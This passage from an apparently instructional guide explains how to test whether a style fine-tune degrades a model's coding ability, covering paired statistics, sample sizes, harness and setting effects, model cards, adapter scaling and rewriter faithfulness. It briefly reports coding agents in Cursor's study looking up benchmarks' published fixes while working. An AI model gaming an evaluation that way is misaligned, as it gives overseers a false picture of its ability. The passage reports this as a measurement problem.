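None of these covers autocompletion. A model that programmers rely on for autocompletion needs a separate infilling test, because it can get worse at infilling while improving at other coding tasks.

A test is saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer separates them. HumanEval is saturated for Jackrong's 27-billion-parameter starting model, which solved 157 of 164 problems, but not for Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only 43% in Shi and colleagues' experiment, so its score could still fall a long way. A test can also be too hard. According to Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 34.4% on version 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 21.1%. A small open model would probably solve so few of those tasks that its score could hardly fall. The older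 version suits it better, even though the top score in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) was 87.64% on October 1 and Vals AI no longer runs that version on new models. As a rough guide, I would look for a test on which the starting model scores between 30% and 80%.

Training data can also contain a benchmark's problems and solutions, which is known as contamination. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original fixes or bug reports for some of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Passing one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description never clearly specified. The parameter still appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning, along with the software version that introduced it. OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often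 failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too. The coding-tool company Cursor found that agents often looked up the published fix while working. Scores fell sharply when Cursor sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access.

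These flaws matter less for comparing a fine-tune with its starting model than for ranking models from different companies. The two models share their earlier training, and both usually fail a task whose tests are impossible to pass. Such tasks still waste part of the sample. Tests that check too little are worse, because they accept half-finished fixes and hide a loss.

Contamination, where test problems appear in the model's training data, can make a loss in coding ability look smaller or larger than it is. A fine-tuned model might reproduce a memorised fix after losing some of the skill needed to write a new one, or it might forget the fix but keep the skill. Problems published after the starting model's training data ended avoid this, as do private problems from the user's own work.

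### Lost and gained problems

A model that solves 70% of a test both before and after a style fine-tune may have solved the same problems each time, or it may have lost a tenth of the problems and gained another tenth. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count losses and gains separately in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, because learning one thing doesn't make up for forgetting another. For example, a model that remembers a rule of NumPy, a Python library, doesn't thereby help someone who needs the syntax of a particular cloud service.

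A lost problem is one that the starting model solved and the tuned model didn't. A gained problem is the reverse. If $b$ of $n$ problems are lost and $c$ are gained, the net loss is

$$\delta = \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are only lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a_0$ before training and $a_1$ after, the share of questions it would lose through guessing alone is

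$$\frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1).$$

The fraction estimates the share of questions the model answered correctly by luck before training, and the bracket is the share it answered wrongly afterwards. With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, their product is 2%. The correction for gains is the same size. If 15% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the corrected figures are 13% and 3%, and the net loss is still 10 percentage points.

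Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 trained models with the models they came from, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. None of the training targeted prose style, and none of the tests required the model to write code. These are some of the results after the correction:

| Model and training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant training | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| s1.1 7B, a little reasoning data | 7.7% | 9.1% |
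| s1.1 32B, a little reasoning data | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| INTELLECT-2 32B, large-scale reinforcement learning | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B, a lot of code reasoning data | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenMath2 8B, a lot of maths data | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Llama's overall score barely changed after assistant training, although more than a fifth of its answers switched between right and wrong. Harmon and colleagues found that most of the training they examined caused low to moderate forgetting, and that larger models usually forgot less. Some models trained on narrow maths or code data forgot far more. Averaging a trained model's weights with the original's, a popular remedy, did not reliably help.

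Coding tests don't need the correction for guessing, because a random guess almost never produces a working program. But a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next, and the correction doesn't remove this variation. The simplest way to measure it is to run the starting model twice on the same problems and count how many results change. If 8% change without any training and 10% change after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have had very little effect.

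### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether a model lost more problems than it gained by a wider margin than chance would explain. It ignores problems on which the two models had the same result, because these don't favour either model. If the fine-tune made no difference, each remaining problem would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

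Suppose the starting model solves 350 of 500 test problems and the tuned model solves 340. If the tuned model fails 30 problems that the starting model solved, and solves 20 that it failed, $z$ is 10 divided by the square root of 50, or 1.4. A gap this large would appear by chance about 16% of the time. If the tuned model instead loses 12 problems and gains 2, $z$ is 2.7. With so few changes, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, which gives 1.3%. The score drops by 2 points in both cases, but only the second is good evidence of harm.

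Someone with only the two totals would have to treat them as independent samples. That gives a $z$ of about 0.7 in both cases, so the clear loss would look like noise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a similar paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions. The tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, then calculates the standard error of those differences. For pass-or-fail results, this method is nearly equivalent to McNemar's test, but it also works when each score is an average over several runs.

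Pairing helps most when both models tend to fail the same problems. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The scores of a fine-tuned model and its starting model should be more strongly correlated than that, so pairing should reduce the variance further.

### How many problems a test needs

The number of problems needed depends on the size of the loss $\delta$ and the share of problems $d$ whose result changes. For one run of each model, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

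$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test would detect a loss of the assumed size four times out of five. If 10% of results change and the true loss is 2 points, the test needs $7.85 \times 0.0996 / 0.0004$, or about 1,950 problems.

| Results that change | Problems needed for a 2-point loss | For a 3-point loss | For a 5-point loss | Smallest loss detectable with 164 problems |
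|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 430 | 150 | 5 points |
| 10% | 1,950 | 860 | 310 | 7 points |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 620 | 10 points |
| 30% | 5,880 | 2,610 | 930 | 12 points |

The last column applies to HumanEval. If 10% of results change, a 7-point loss means the model newly fails roughly 14 problems and newly solves 3. The FORM model's drop of one problem is therefore compatible with no harm or with a loss of a few points.

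A tester can combine several coding tests to get a useful number of problems, but should also look at each test's results separately, because an average that includes easy function-writing problems can hide a loss on contest problems.

The standard error formula assumes that problems are independent, so it understates the error when they are related. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from at most 12 Python projects, and a model that struggles with one project's code may fail many of its tasks. Miller accounts for this by calculating the standard error from groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

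### Repeated runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agentic coding scores vary by chance. They ran three models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Someone who ran each model once could easily mistake a gap of 2 or 3 points for an effect of training.

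The variation is large because agents build on their own earlier steps. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small early differences led to different solutions. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. More than a third of the tasks could therefore count as lost or gained without any change to the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points isn't universal, so testers should measure the variation in their own setup.

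Repeated runs reduce this noise. In Miller's full formula, the quantity that has to be small is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right),$$

where $\omega^2$ is how much the models' true difference varies from problem to problem, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure each model's luck on a single attempt, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs. Running the starting model twice gives an estimate of the luck. If 8% of its results change, then $\sigma_A^2$ is about 0.04.

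Suppose that 10% of results change between the starting model and the fine-tune, and that 8 of those 10 points are luck. Detecting a 2-point loss then takes about 1,950 problems with one run of each model. Five runs of each reduce the quantity in brackets from 0.10 to 0.036, and the number of problems needed to about 700. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, five runs lower the smallest detectable loss from about 7 points to 4. More runs could lower it only to about 3, because 164 problems are a small sample of all the code a user might want.

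The tester should average each problem's results over the runs before comparing the models. Counting five runs of 164 problems as 820 separate problems would make the result look more certain than it is.

Setting the temperature to zero is not a good substitute for repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues still found substantial variation at zero, because the software that runs a model doesn't do its arithmetic exactly the same way every time. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn variation between runs, which repeated runs would average out, into variation between problems, which they can't reduce.

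### Setting a non-inferiority margin

To show that any loss in coding ability is acceptably small, a user should set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they are willing to accept, before running the test. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the loss and accept the model's coding only if the whole interval lies below the margin. Failing to find a significant loss isn't enough, because a small enough test will rarely detect a loss even when there is one.

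For one run of each model, the standard error of the loss is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

In the 500-problem example, with 30 problems lost and 20 gained, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 4.8. The model passes if the allowed margin is 5 points but fails if it is 3. With 12 lost and 2 gained, the interval is a loss of 0.5 to 3.5 points. That loss is statistically significant, but the model still passes with the 5-point margin because the loss is small, though probably real.

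HumanEval has too few problems to show that a loss is within a strict margin. If the tuned model lost eight problems and gained eight, its score would be unchanged, but the confidence interval would still include a loss of 4.8 points. If 10% of results change and there is no true loss, a tester needs about 870 problems for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is under 3 points. If the true loss is 1 point, the tester needs about 1,960, because the test then has to distinguish 1 point from 3.

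### Kim's Terminal-Bench runs

In *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026), Kim, a developer who publishes as bytkim, compared two fine-tunes of Qwen3.6-27B with the original on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The fine-tunes were trained on transcripts of agents completing coding tasks, to make the model better at using a particular harness. The comparison is therefore a useful example of testing, but it isn't evidence about the effects of training on prose style.

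Kim used QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter while the original weights stay compressed. Kim trained version 1 on about 1,600 transcripts, mostly from closed models and without their reasoning. Version 2 was trained on about 1,200 transcripts from open models, with their reasoning included. The main tests used Pi, a small harness that lets the model read, write and edit files and run commands. Each model attempted the 89 tasks once.

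| Model in Pi | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 38 | 42.7% |
| Version 1 | 25 | 28.1% |
| Version 2 | 36 | 40.4% |

If the runs are treated as independent samples, the gap between the original and version 1 gives

$$z = \frac{0.427-0.281}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.427 \times 0.573}{89}+\dfrac{0.281 \times 0.719}{89}}} \approx 2.1,$$

which is just significant at the 5% level. The gap for version 2 gives a $z$ of 0.3, which is noise.

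McNemar's test would be better, but it needs the result of every task, and Kim gives only totals. The totals still limit the possible values of $z$. If version 1 lost 13 tasks and gained none, $z$ would be 3.6. If it lost all 38 that the original passed and gained 25 others, $z$ would be only 1.6. Version 1's loss is significant as long as no more than 43 of the 89 tasks changed result. For version 2, $z$ is at most 1.4, with two losses and no gains, which is too low to be significant.

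The evidence that version 1 lost coding ability is weaker than it looks. Its passes and failures cover only 87 of the 89 tasks, and Kim's score counts the two missing tasks as failures. If both had passed, the $z$ of 2.1 would fall to 1.7. Real damage is still plausible, because Kim saw failed tool calls, refusals and reasoning loops in version 1's transcripts. Kim suspects that some of the training transcripts were badly exported.

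The interval for version 2 runs from a gain of about 12 points to a loss of about 17, so the result doesn't show that it is as good as the original. The comparison was also unfair, because version 2 had one hour per task and the original had three. Version 2 tended to keep exploring until it ran out of time, so it might have beaten the original with a three-hour limit.

Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1, including eight that had too few resources for at least one valid solution. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in *Benchmarks as Software* that the corrections raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but barely changed their order. The stable order is reassuring when comparing very different agents, but less so when the result depends on two tasks.

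Harness differences were as large as the apparent damage from training. These are the results for the original Qwen3.6-27B:

| Harness | Precision of the weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2, as reported by Qwen | 16-bit | 59.3% |
| Pi | 4-bit | 42.7% |
| Codex CLI | 4-bit | 34.8% |
| OpenHands | 8-bit | 24.7% |

The Codex CLI figure is unofficial because Kim had to retry some tasks and combine the results. In Pi, version 2 scored 19 points below Qwen's published figure, but the original model scored 17 points below it in the same setup, so the setup accounts for nearly all of version 2's gap. Someone who compared version 2 only with the published figure might blame the training instead.

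Kim also trained two fine-tunes for OpenHands on different sets of transcripts. One passed 31 tasks, compared with 22 for the original model. But the original ran at 8-bit precision and the fine-tune at 4-bit, so we also can't attribute this gain to training alone.

### Keeping everything else the same

Switching harnesses can change a model's score by more than any fine-tune in this reference did. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral-2, a large open coding model, solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in one harness and 34.9% in another. A comparison should therefore run every model in the same version of the same harness, with the same instructions and tools.

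Time limits and hardware are also part of the setup. According to ZenML, Anthropic found that infrastructure choices could shift its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores by several points. Terminal-Bench chose time limits generous enough not to affect strong models' scores, and version 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task. It also advises rerunning models whenever the tasks or resources change, so an old score for the starting model isn't a safe baseline.

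Sampling settings can even reverse the result. DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for agentic coding, again with no connection to prose style. Bjarnason and colleagues' ten-run averages allow a direct comparison with its starting model:

| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-preview |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym harness, each model's recommended temperature | 23.9% | 34.4% |
| R2E-Gym harness, temperature 0 | 22.3% | 19.2% |
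| nano-agent harness, temperature 0 | 16.4% | 20.4% |

In R2E-Gym, the fine-tune gained 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but lost 3.1 points at temperature zero. Both results are probably real, so averaging more runs wouldn't make them agree. Testers should use the same settings as users. If the developer of a style fine-tune recommends a new temperature for fiction, it makes sense to also test code at the starting model's recommended settings.

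Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, can damage a model even without fine-tuning. Hobbyists often run 4-bit files, while companies usually publish scores for 16-bit ones. The original and fine-tuned models should therefore be tested at the same precision, and ideally quantized with the same software.

The model also has to be tested in the same reasoning mode before and after fine-tuning. The Arabic-adapted Gemma model's HumanEval score depended heavily on whether it could reason before answering. Fine-tuning on style might stop a model from reasoning at all if the training examples contain only final answers. The tester should check for this, since it would be a side effect of the fine-tuning that the user might be able to fix by changing a setting.

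The chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, may also differ. When Harmon and colleagues gave raw coding models questions in a chat template, the models often surrounded their answers with code, and forgetting looked severe. Forgetting was much lower when the prompt contained worked examples instead. A model downloaded with an altered or missing template could show a similar false loss.

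The software also has to find the answer in the model's text. Harmon and colleagues found that the Nemotron models often put their answers inside Python code, and that another code-trained model gave a number when the test required a letter. Some of the forgetting in those models may therefore be a failure to give the answer in the required format.

The same problem can make a fine-tune look much better than its starting model. hesamation trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Claude-style reasoning and tested both versions on 70 MMLU-Pro questions, five from each of 14 subjects. The number of right answers rose from 30 (42.86%) to 53 (75.71%). Despite the small sample, this 33-point gain is far too large to be chance, with a $z$ of about 4 even if the two runs are treated as independent.

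The starting model's score looks suspiciously low. Jackrong's test of the closely related Qwen3.6-27B found 297 of 350 MMLU-Pro answers correct, or 85%. Qwen also reports that the 35-billion-parameter starting model solves 73.4% of SWE-bench Verified, which would be odd for a model that fails most academic questions. The scoring program accepted only answers in a particular form, so the starting model may have given many right answers in other forms, or it may have reached the output limit before answering. Even after the gain, the fine-tune scored below 85%. If the starting model's true score is near that level, the fine-tune could have lost some ability while appearing to gain 33 points. hesamation sensibly describes the test that showed this gain as a rough check, not a full benchmark.

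Before comparing two models, a tester should check that the starting model roughly reproduces its published score under similar settings. If it scores far lower, the tester should fix the setup first. Saving every output lets the tester score it twice, once as the user's software would and once after extracting the code by hand. If the tuned model does worse only under the first method, it can still write the program but no longer delivers it in a form the software can use.

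## How to decide whether to adopt a style-tuned model

Testing a style-tuned model shows how much better it writes and how much worse it codes. Combining these results into one score requires deciding how much coding loss a given writing gain justifies, and a large enough writing gain could then outweigh code that no longer runs. It is safer to set a minimum writing gain and a maximum coding loss before testing, and to accept only a model that meets both limits.

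### Choosing between checkpoints

Developers often save several checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training. A user can plot them with coding loss on the horizontal axis and writing gain on the vertical axis, then discard any checkpoint that another one beats on both measures.

Suppose a user compares three checkpoints with the starting model on 1,000 coding problems and in 200 blind comparisons of prose. Before testing, the user decides that the 95% interval for the coding loss must lie entirely below 3 points, and the 95% interval for the prose win rate entirely above 50%.

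| Invented data | Problems lost and gained | Coding loss in points (95% interval) | Prose win rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 45 and 35 | 1.0 (−0.8 to 2.8) | 62% (55% to 69%) |
| Checkpoint B | 65 and 40 | 2.5 (0.5 to 4.5) | 60% (53% to 67%) |
| Checkpoint C | 80 and 40 | 4.0 (1.9 to 6.1) | 71% (65% to 77%) |

A does better than B on both measures, so the user discards B. The differences could be due to chance, but B did not do better on either measure. C writes best but does not meet the coding limit, so the user adopts A.

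With a combined score, the winner would have depended on the weights. Subtracting the coding loss from the win rate puts C ahead of A by 67 to 61. If each point of coding loss counts four times, A leads by 58 to 55.

C's interval includes losses both below and above the 3-point margin, so the test is inconclusive about whether C harms coding too much. A user who badly wants C's prose could test it on more problems, but shouldn't raise the margin after seeing the result.

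When a user picks the best of several checkpoints, part of its lead is usually luck, so the user should retest it on new prompts and problems. For *B1-27B*, schneewolflabs tried an adapter at three strengths and measured how far the output was from contemporary fiction (lower is better). In single runs, the quarter-strength version scored 0.473 and the starting model 0.525. The apparent gain disappeared over repeated runs, in which the quarter-strength version averaged 0.57 and the starting model 0.56.

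### An adapter that missed its target

The *Obscura Qwen3.6 27B* project also set a limit in advance, counting only a prose score of 0.950 or less as an improvement. The score averages how far eight surface features, such as variety of vocabulary, lie from human writing. The project trained an adapter on 220 preference pairs, in which a chapter by a human author was preferred to an attempt by a model called Vorarbeiter.

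The developer tested the adapter on Vorarbeiter and on another model, Qwen3.6-27B-TIES. The other test was of tool use rather than coding.

| | Prose distance (lower is better) | Tool-use cases passed, out of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Vorarbeiter | 1.020 | 41 |
| Vorarbeiter with the adapter (Obscura) | 1.140 | 40 |
| TIES | 0.980 | 35 |
| TIES with the adapter | 0.926 | 35 |

Obscura should be rejected because it missed the target, regardless of its effect on tool use. In ten blind comparisons, one reader chose Obscura and Vorarbeiter about equally often, but ten pairs are only enough to detect a very strong preference.

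Of the four versions, plain Vorarbeiter is best for tool use, and TIES with the adapter is best for prose. But the adapter improved TIES's prose score by only 0.054, and the developer says the measure can't distinguish differences below about 0.07. On an earlier version of the measure, the same model scored 1.045 in one run and 0.893 in another.

The adapter seems to affect the two models in opposite directions, and the effects differ by about 2.2 standard errors. The developer suspects that training pushed the adapter away from Vorarbeiter's own writing, which would destabilise Vorarbeiter but not TIES. Whatever the cause, an adapter's published score may not hold on a different starting model.

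### A test procedure

1. Name the tasks. List what the model will actually do, such as drafting release notes, fixing Python files or returning JSON, and set the coding margin and the smallest worthwhile gain in writing.
2. Freeze the settings. Keep everything except the model the same, with prompts and sampling settings that match the intended use. Small details count. On Obscura's tool-use test, one decision changed at temperature zero when the developer turned on speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a model by drafting several tokens and checking them together.
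3. Run the starting model first, preferably twice, and fix any fault in the setup or the choice of problems before testing the fine-tune.
4. Test both models on the user's own problems. Old bugs with working tests are ideal, as long as the model can't see the fix. A few dozen can reveal only a large loss, so most users will also need a public test to reach an adequate sample size.
5. Read the failures. Sort them into wrong programs, broken formatting, refusals, loops and timeouts, because a setting may fix some of these but not others. Read some of the passes too.
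6. Decide by the limits from step 1. If the result is inconclusive, add problems or keep the starting model.

A model can keep its benchmark scores and still be unusable for code. Featherless' *Elster-Qwen3.6-27B* (2026) describes a model made by merging three adapters, including two for prose, into another fine-tune. Its scores on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and TruthfulQA showed no measurable change, and it passed 46 of 47 tool-use cases. But in thinking mode, when asked for a Python function, it could get stuck in a loop writing Hemlock, another programming language. Hemlock also appeared in its responses to 18% of unrelated prompts. Tests that score only the final answer missed the fault, but reading a few transcripts would have quickly revealed it.

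### Reading a model card

Some model cards report scores that belong to a different model. *Qwen3.6-27B — Claude Opus Reasoning Distilled*, by rico03, describes a model fine-tuned on about 14,000 examples of Claude's reasoning style. The card gives Qwen's official results for the starting model, including 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and states that "the fine-tune inherits this capability". That is an assumption, because training changed weights throughout the model. For the fine-tune, the card gives the training loss, time and hardware, and lists the MMLU-Pro result as "coming soon". The training loss of 0.305 measures how well the model predicts the Claude examples, so it doesn't show whether the model can still fix a bug.

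The assumption may be right, but someone has to test it. bottlecapai's *ThinkingCap-Qwen3.6-27B* is a fine-tune of the same starting model, meant to shorten its reasoning rather than change its prose. Its card reports five runs of each model under the same settings. The score on LiveCodeBench rose from 80.7% to 84.3%, while the score on Claw-Eval, an agentic test, fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Both changes are larger than variation between runs would explain, although the card's intervals don't account for chance in which problems the tests contain. The card lists scores for both models, so a reader can see that the fine-tune helped on one kind of task and probably hurt on another.

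Qwen reports a score of 83.9% for the starting model on LiveCodeBench v6. A reader who compared the fine-tune's 84.3% with that score would have seen almost no gain.

A reader should also check which model the card uses for comparison. Elster's card compares it with Wichtel, the fine-tune it came from, so the scores don't show any loss from Wichtel's own training. The reader should also check that the published files are the ones the developer tested. In *simple-llm-lora*, thisisandreeeee tested an adapter at quarter strength but published it at full strength. The developer discloses this on the card, but a user who loads the adapter with the default settings gets a different model from the one scored in the table.

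A total score can also mislead, because it can rise without the model passing more programs. On B1-27B's model card, the score on a 38-program coding test rises from 73.4% for the base model to 75.9% for the tuned one. The breakdown by difficulty shows that each model passed 28 programs, so the rise must come from how the test weights or scores them.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, examined 198 model cards from a random sample of popular fine-tuned language models. Of these, 73% included evaluation numbers, but only three cards reported results from more than one training run. This omission matters most to someone who plans to repeat the training, since anyone who downloads the model gets the version the developer tested. Even then, the developer may have released the luckiest of several runs, and two of the cards said that the released model was the best of three.

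A model card without results can still be useful if it states what hasn't been tested. *Qwen3.5 9B Existence Code* lists the remaining tests, including a comparison with the starting model, and says that "benchmarked improvements over the base model have not yet been established". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for safety information, requiring anyone who fine-tunes a model to update or replace its safety card with new evaluations. The same rule would make sense for coding scores.

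### Prompting, or using the adapter only for prose

A user may not need one style-tuned model for both prose and code. The simplest alternative is to instruct the original model to use the style when it writes prose, and to leave that instruction out when it codes. This can't harm its coding, because the weights don't change.

A prompt can still make the prose itself less accurate. thisisandreeeee compared a prompt with the quarter-strength adapter on 100 technical questions, both meant to make Qwen3.5-4B write simpler English. A DeepSeek model scored the answers from 0 to 1:

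| | Words per sentence | Simplicity | Technical adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.9 | 0.658 | 0.683 |
| With a prompt for simple English | 11.2 | 0.748 | 0.592 |
| With the adapter at quarter strength | 15.4 | 0.792 | 0.719 |

The prompt shortened the sentences most, but the answers became less adequate. A milder prompt might have reduced adequacy less. The comparison is confounded because the adapted model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, while the other two always took the most likely token. The comparison also covered explanations rather than working code. For literary styles, the earlier experiments favour fine-tuning over prompting, so a prompt may not change the style enough.

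Another option is to load the style adapter for prose and switch it off for code. With the adapter off, the model has its original weights, so it needs no new coding test. The user gets the full style in prose and loses no coding ability. This requires the developer to have published the adapter separately. If the only download is a merged model, the user can keep the original model as well and use that for code.

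Tasks that mix prose and code are harder. A README contains prose and commands, and a coding agent may explain a bug in the same answer that fixes it. If the adapter is on for such a task, the user should include that task in the coding test. Otherwise, the agent can finish the code with the adapter off, then turn it on to write the explanation.

### Scaling and averaging weights

A user can also apply the adapter at partial strength. If $W_0$ is a matrix of original weights and $\Delta W$ is the change the adapter makes, the new weights are

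$$W' = W_0 + \lambda\,\Delta W,$$

as in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026). Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the starting model and setting it to 1 gives the full fine-tune. Trying other values requires no further training.

Averaging the weights of the starting and tuned models does the same thing, since

$$(1-\lambda)W_0 + \lambda(W_0+\Delta W) = W_0 + \lambda\,\Delta W.$$

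This works even for a fine-tune that changed all the weights, as long as the user has both models.

Each adapter strength can be plotted as another checkpoint. Ideally, a middle strength would keep most of the style and lose little coding ability, but the measured results are not encouraging. At quarter strength, B1-27B passed the same 42 of 47 tool-use cases as its starting model and the same number of programs, but its prose was no closer to human fiction. Weakening the adapter may have avoided the harm by removing most of its effect.

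A weaker adapter is not always safer. At half strength, Obscura's adapter made Vorarbeiter's prose worse by 3.5 standard errors, at least as much as at full strength. Tool use stayed at 41 of 47.

*CFA* (2026) tested nine averages of a vision-language model and a version of it trained for navigation, and reports that any move back towards the original model lost some of the navigation skill. The training was reinforcement learning for a task, not style training, and the paper was promoting a rival method. Harmon and colleagues' wider comparison found that averaging didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

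Values above 1 are even riskier. *LARA* (2026) tested a different kind of adapter at three times its trained strength. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from 1.71 to 219.

### Rewriting the prose afterwards

The last option is to use the starting model without tuning it and have a separate model, such as Unslopper, rewrite its prose. The code then comes from an unchanged model, but the rewriter can change facts, numbers, names or commands in the prose, and a reader who sees only the final version can't tell.

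*claudish-style-adapter* describes an adapter that translates between plain English and "Claudish", Claude's characteristic prose style. adamrotmil started with about 32,000 texts and used an existing translator to generate matching passages. An embedding-based filter compared the meaning of the two versions in each pair and kept 21,800 pairs. adamrotmil then added 5,000 longer synthetic pairs and trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to translate in both directions.

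The evaluation used texts held out from training. Claude scored style and faithfulness from 1 to 5, and the maximum similarity score is 1.

| Text and direction | Similarity to the reference rewrite | Similarity in meaning | Style | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, into Claudish | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Standard, into plain English | 0.90 | 0.86 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Over 800 characters, into Claudish | 0.88 | 0.78 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
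| Over 800 characters, into plain English | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

Filtering the training pairs for meaning did not produce a faithful rewriter. The similarity scores were also a poor measure of faithfulness. For text rewritten into Claudish, similarity to the reference was slightly higher on long passages than on standard ones, but faithfulness was half as high. Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so a passage with the wrong port number can score almost the same as one with the right number.

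adamrotmil is candid about these faults. The adapter sometimes adds unrelated content to long passages, and it may answer a text that looks like an instruction instead of rewriting it. The card says it isn't meant for code blocks, and for important work it recommends giving a capable model a style guide instead.

Other rewriters also change meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. The output of a capable model with a good prompt therefore also needs to be checked for changes in meaning.

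### Checking what a rewriter changed

Code is the easiest part to protect, because a script can hide it from the rewriter. Before the rewrite, the script replaces every code block, command, file path and identifier with a numbered placeholder. Afterwards, it checks that each placeholder appears exactly as often as before and restores the original text.

A script can also list the numbers, units, dates and names in both versions and compare the lists. This catches "8080" becoming "8008", but if the original says that one program took 3 seconds and another took 5, it misses a rewrite that swaps the times. A large change in length is another warning sign. On long inputs, the first version of the Claudish adapter returned about a fifth of the original length, and the current one returns about two-thirds.

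Changes such as "often" to "always" are harder to catch, and a judge model isn't reliable without clear instructions. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one such change in each of 80 passages. Judges saw each change either in the otherwise untouched passage or in a version where a model had reworded everything else, and they should have rejected both. In a further test, they judged the reworded versions again with a checklist covering certainty, frequency, scope, negation and cause.

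| Judge | Wrongly approved, rest untouched | Wrongly approved, rest reworded | Reworded, with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

A full rewrite contains many harmless differences, and all four judges missed more of the planted changes in full rewrites. In one case, DeepSeek identified the change from "often" to "always" but rated it minor and approved the passage. It rejected the same text when given the checklist.

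The checklist takes little effort and is clearly worth using, but Kaliutau didn't test how often it rejects a faithful rewrite. The experiment's only harmless change was an added heading, and GLM with the checklist rejected about 10% of the rewrites that had one. A user can measure how often the judge misses a harmful change and how often it rejects a faithful rewrite by giving it some rewrites with planted changes and some that a person has carefully checked.

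People don't always agree on what counts as the same meaning either. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged 282 rewritten claims and accepted 81.8% of them. Their agreement score was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It helps to ask a narrower question, such as whether the original could be true while the rewrite is false.

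The number of texts to check depends on how many facts each contains. If a rewriter changes 1% of facts, a document with 50 facts has about a 39% chance of containing an error. Even if a check of 100 rewritten documents finds no errors, up to about 3% of the documents the rewriter produces could still contain them. If a check fails, the software can keep the original paragraph.
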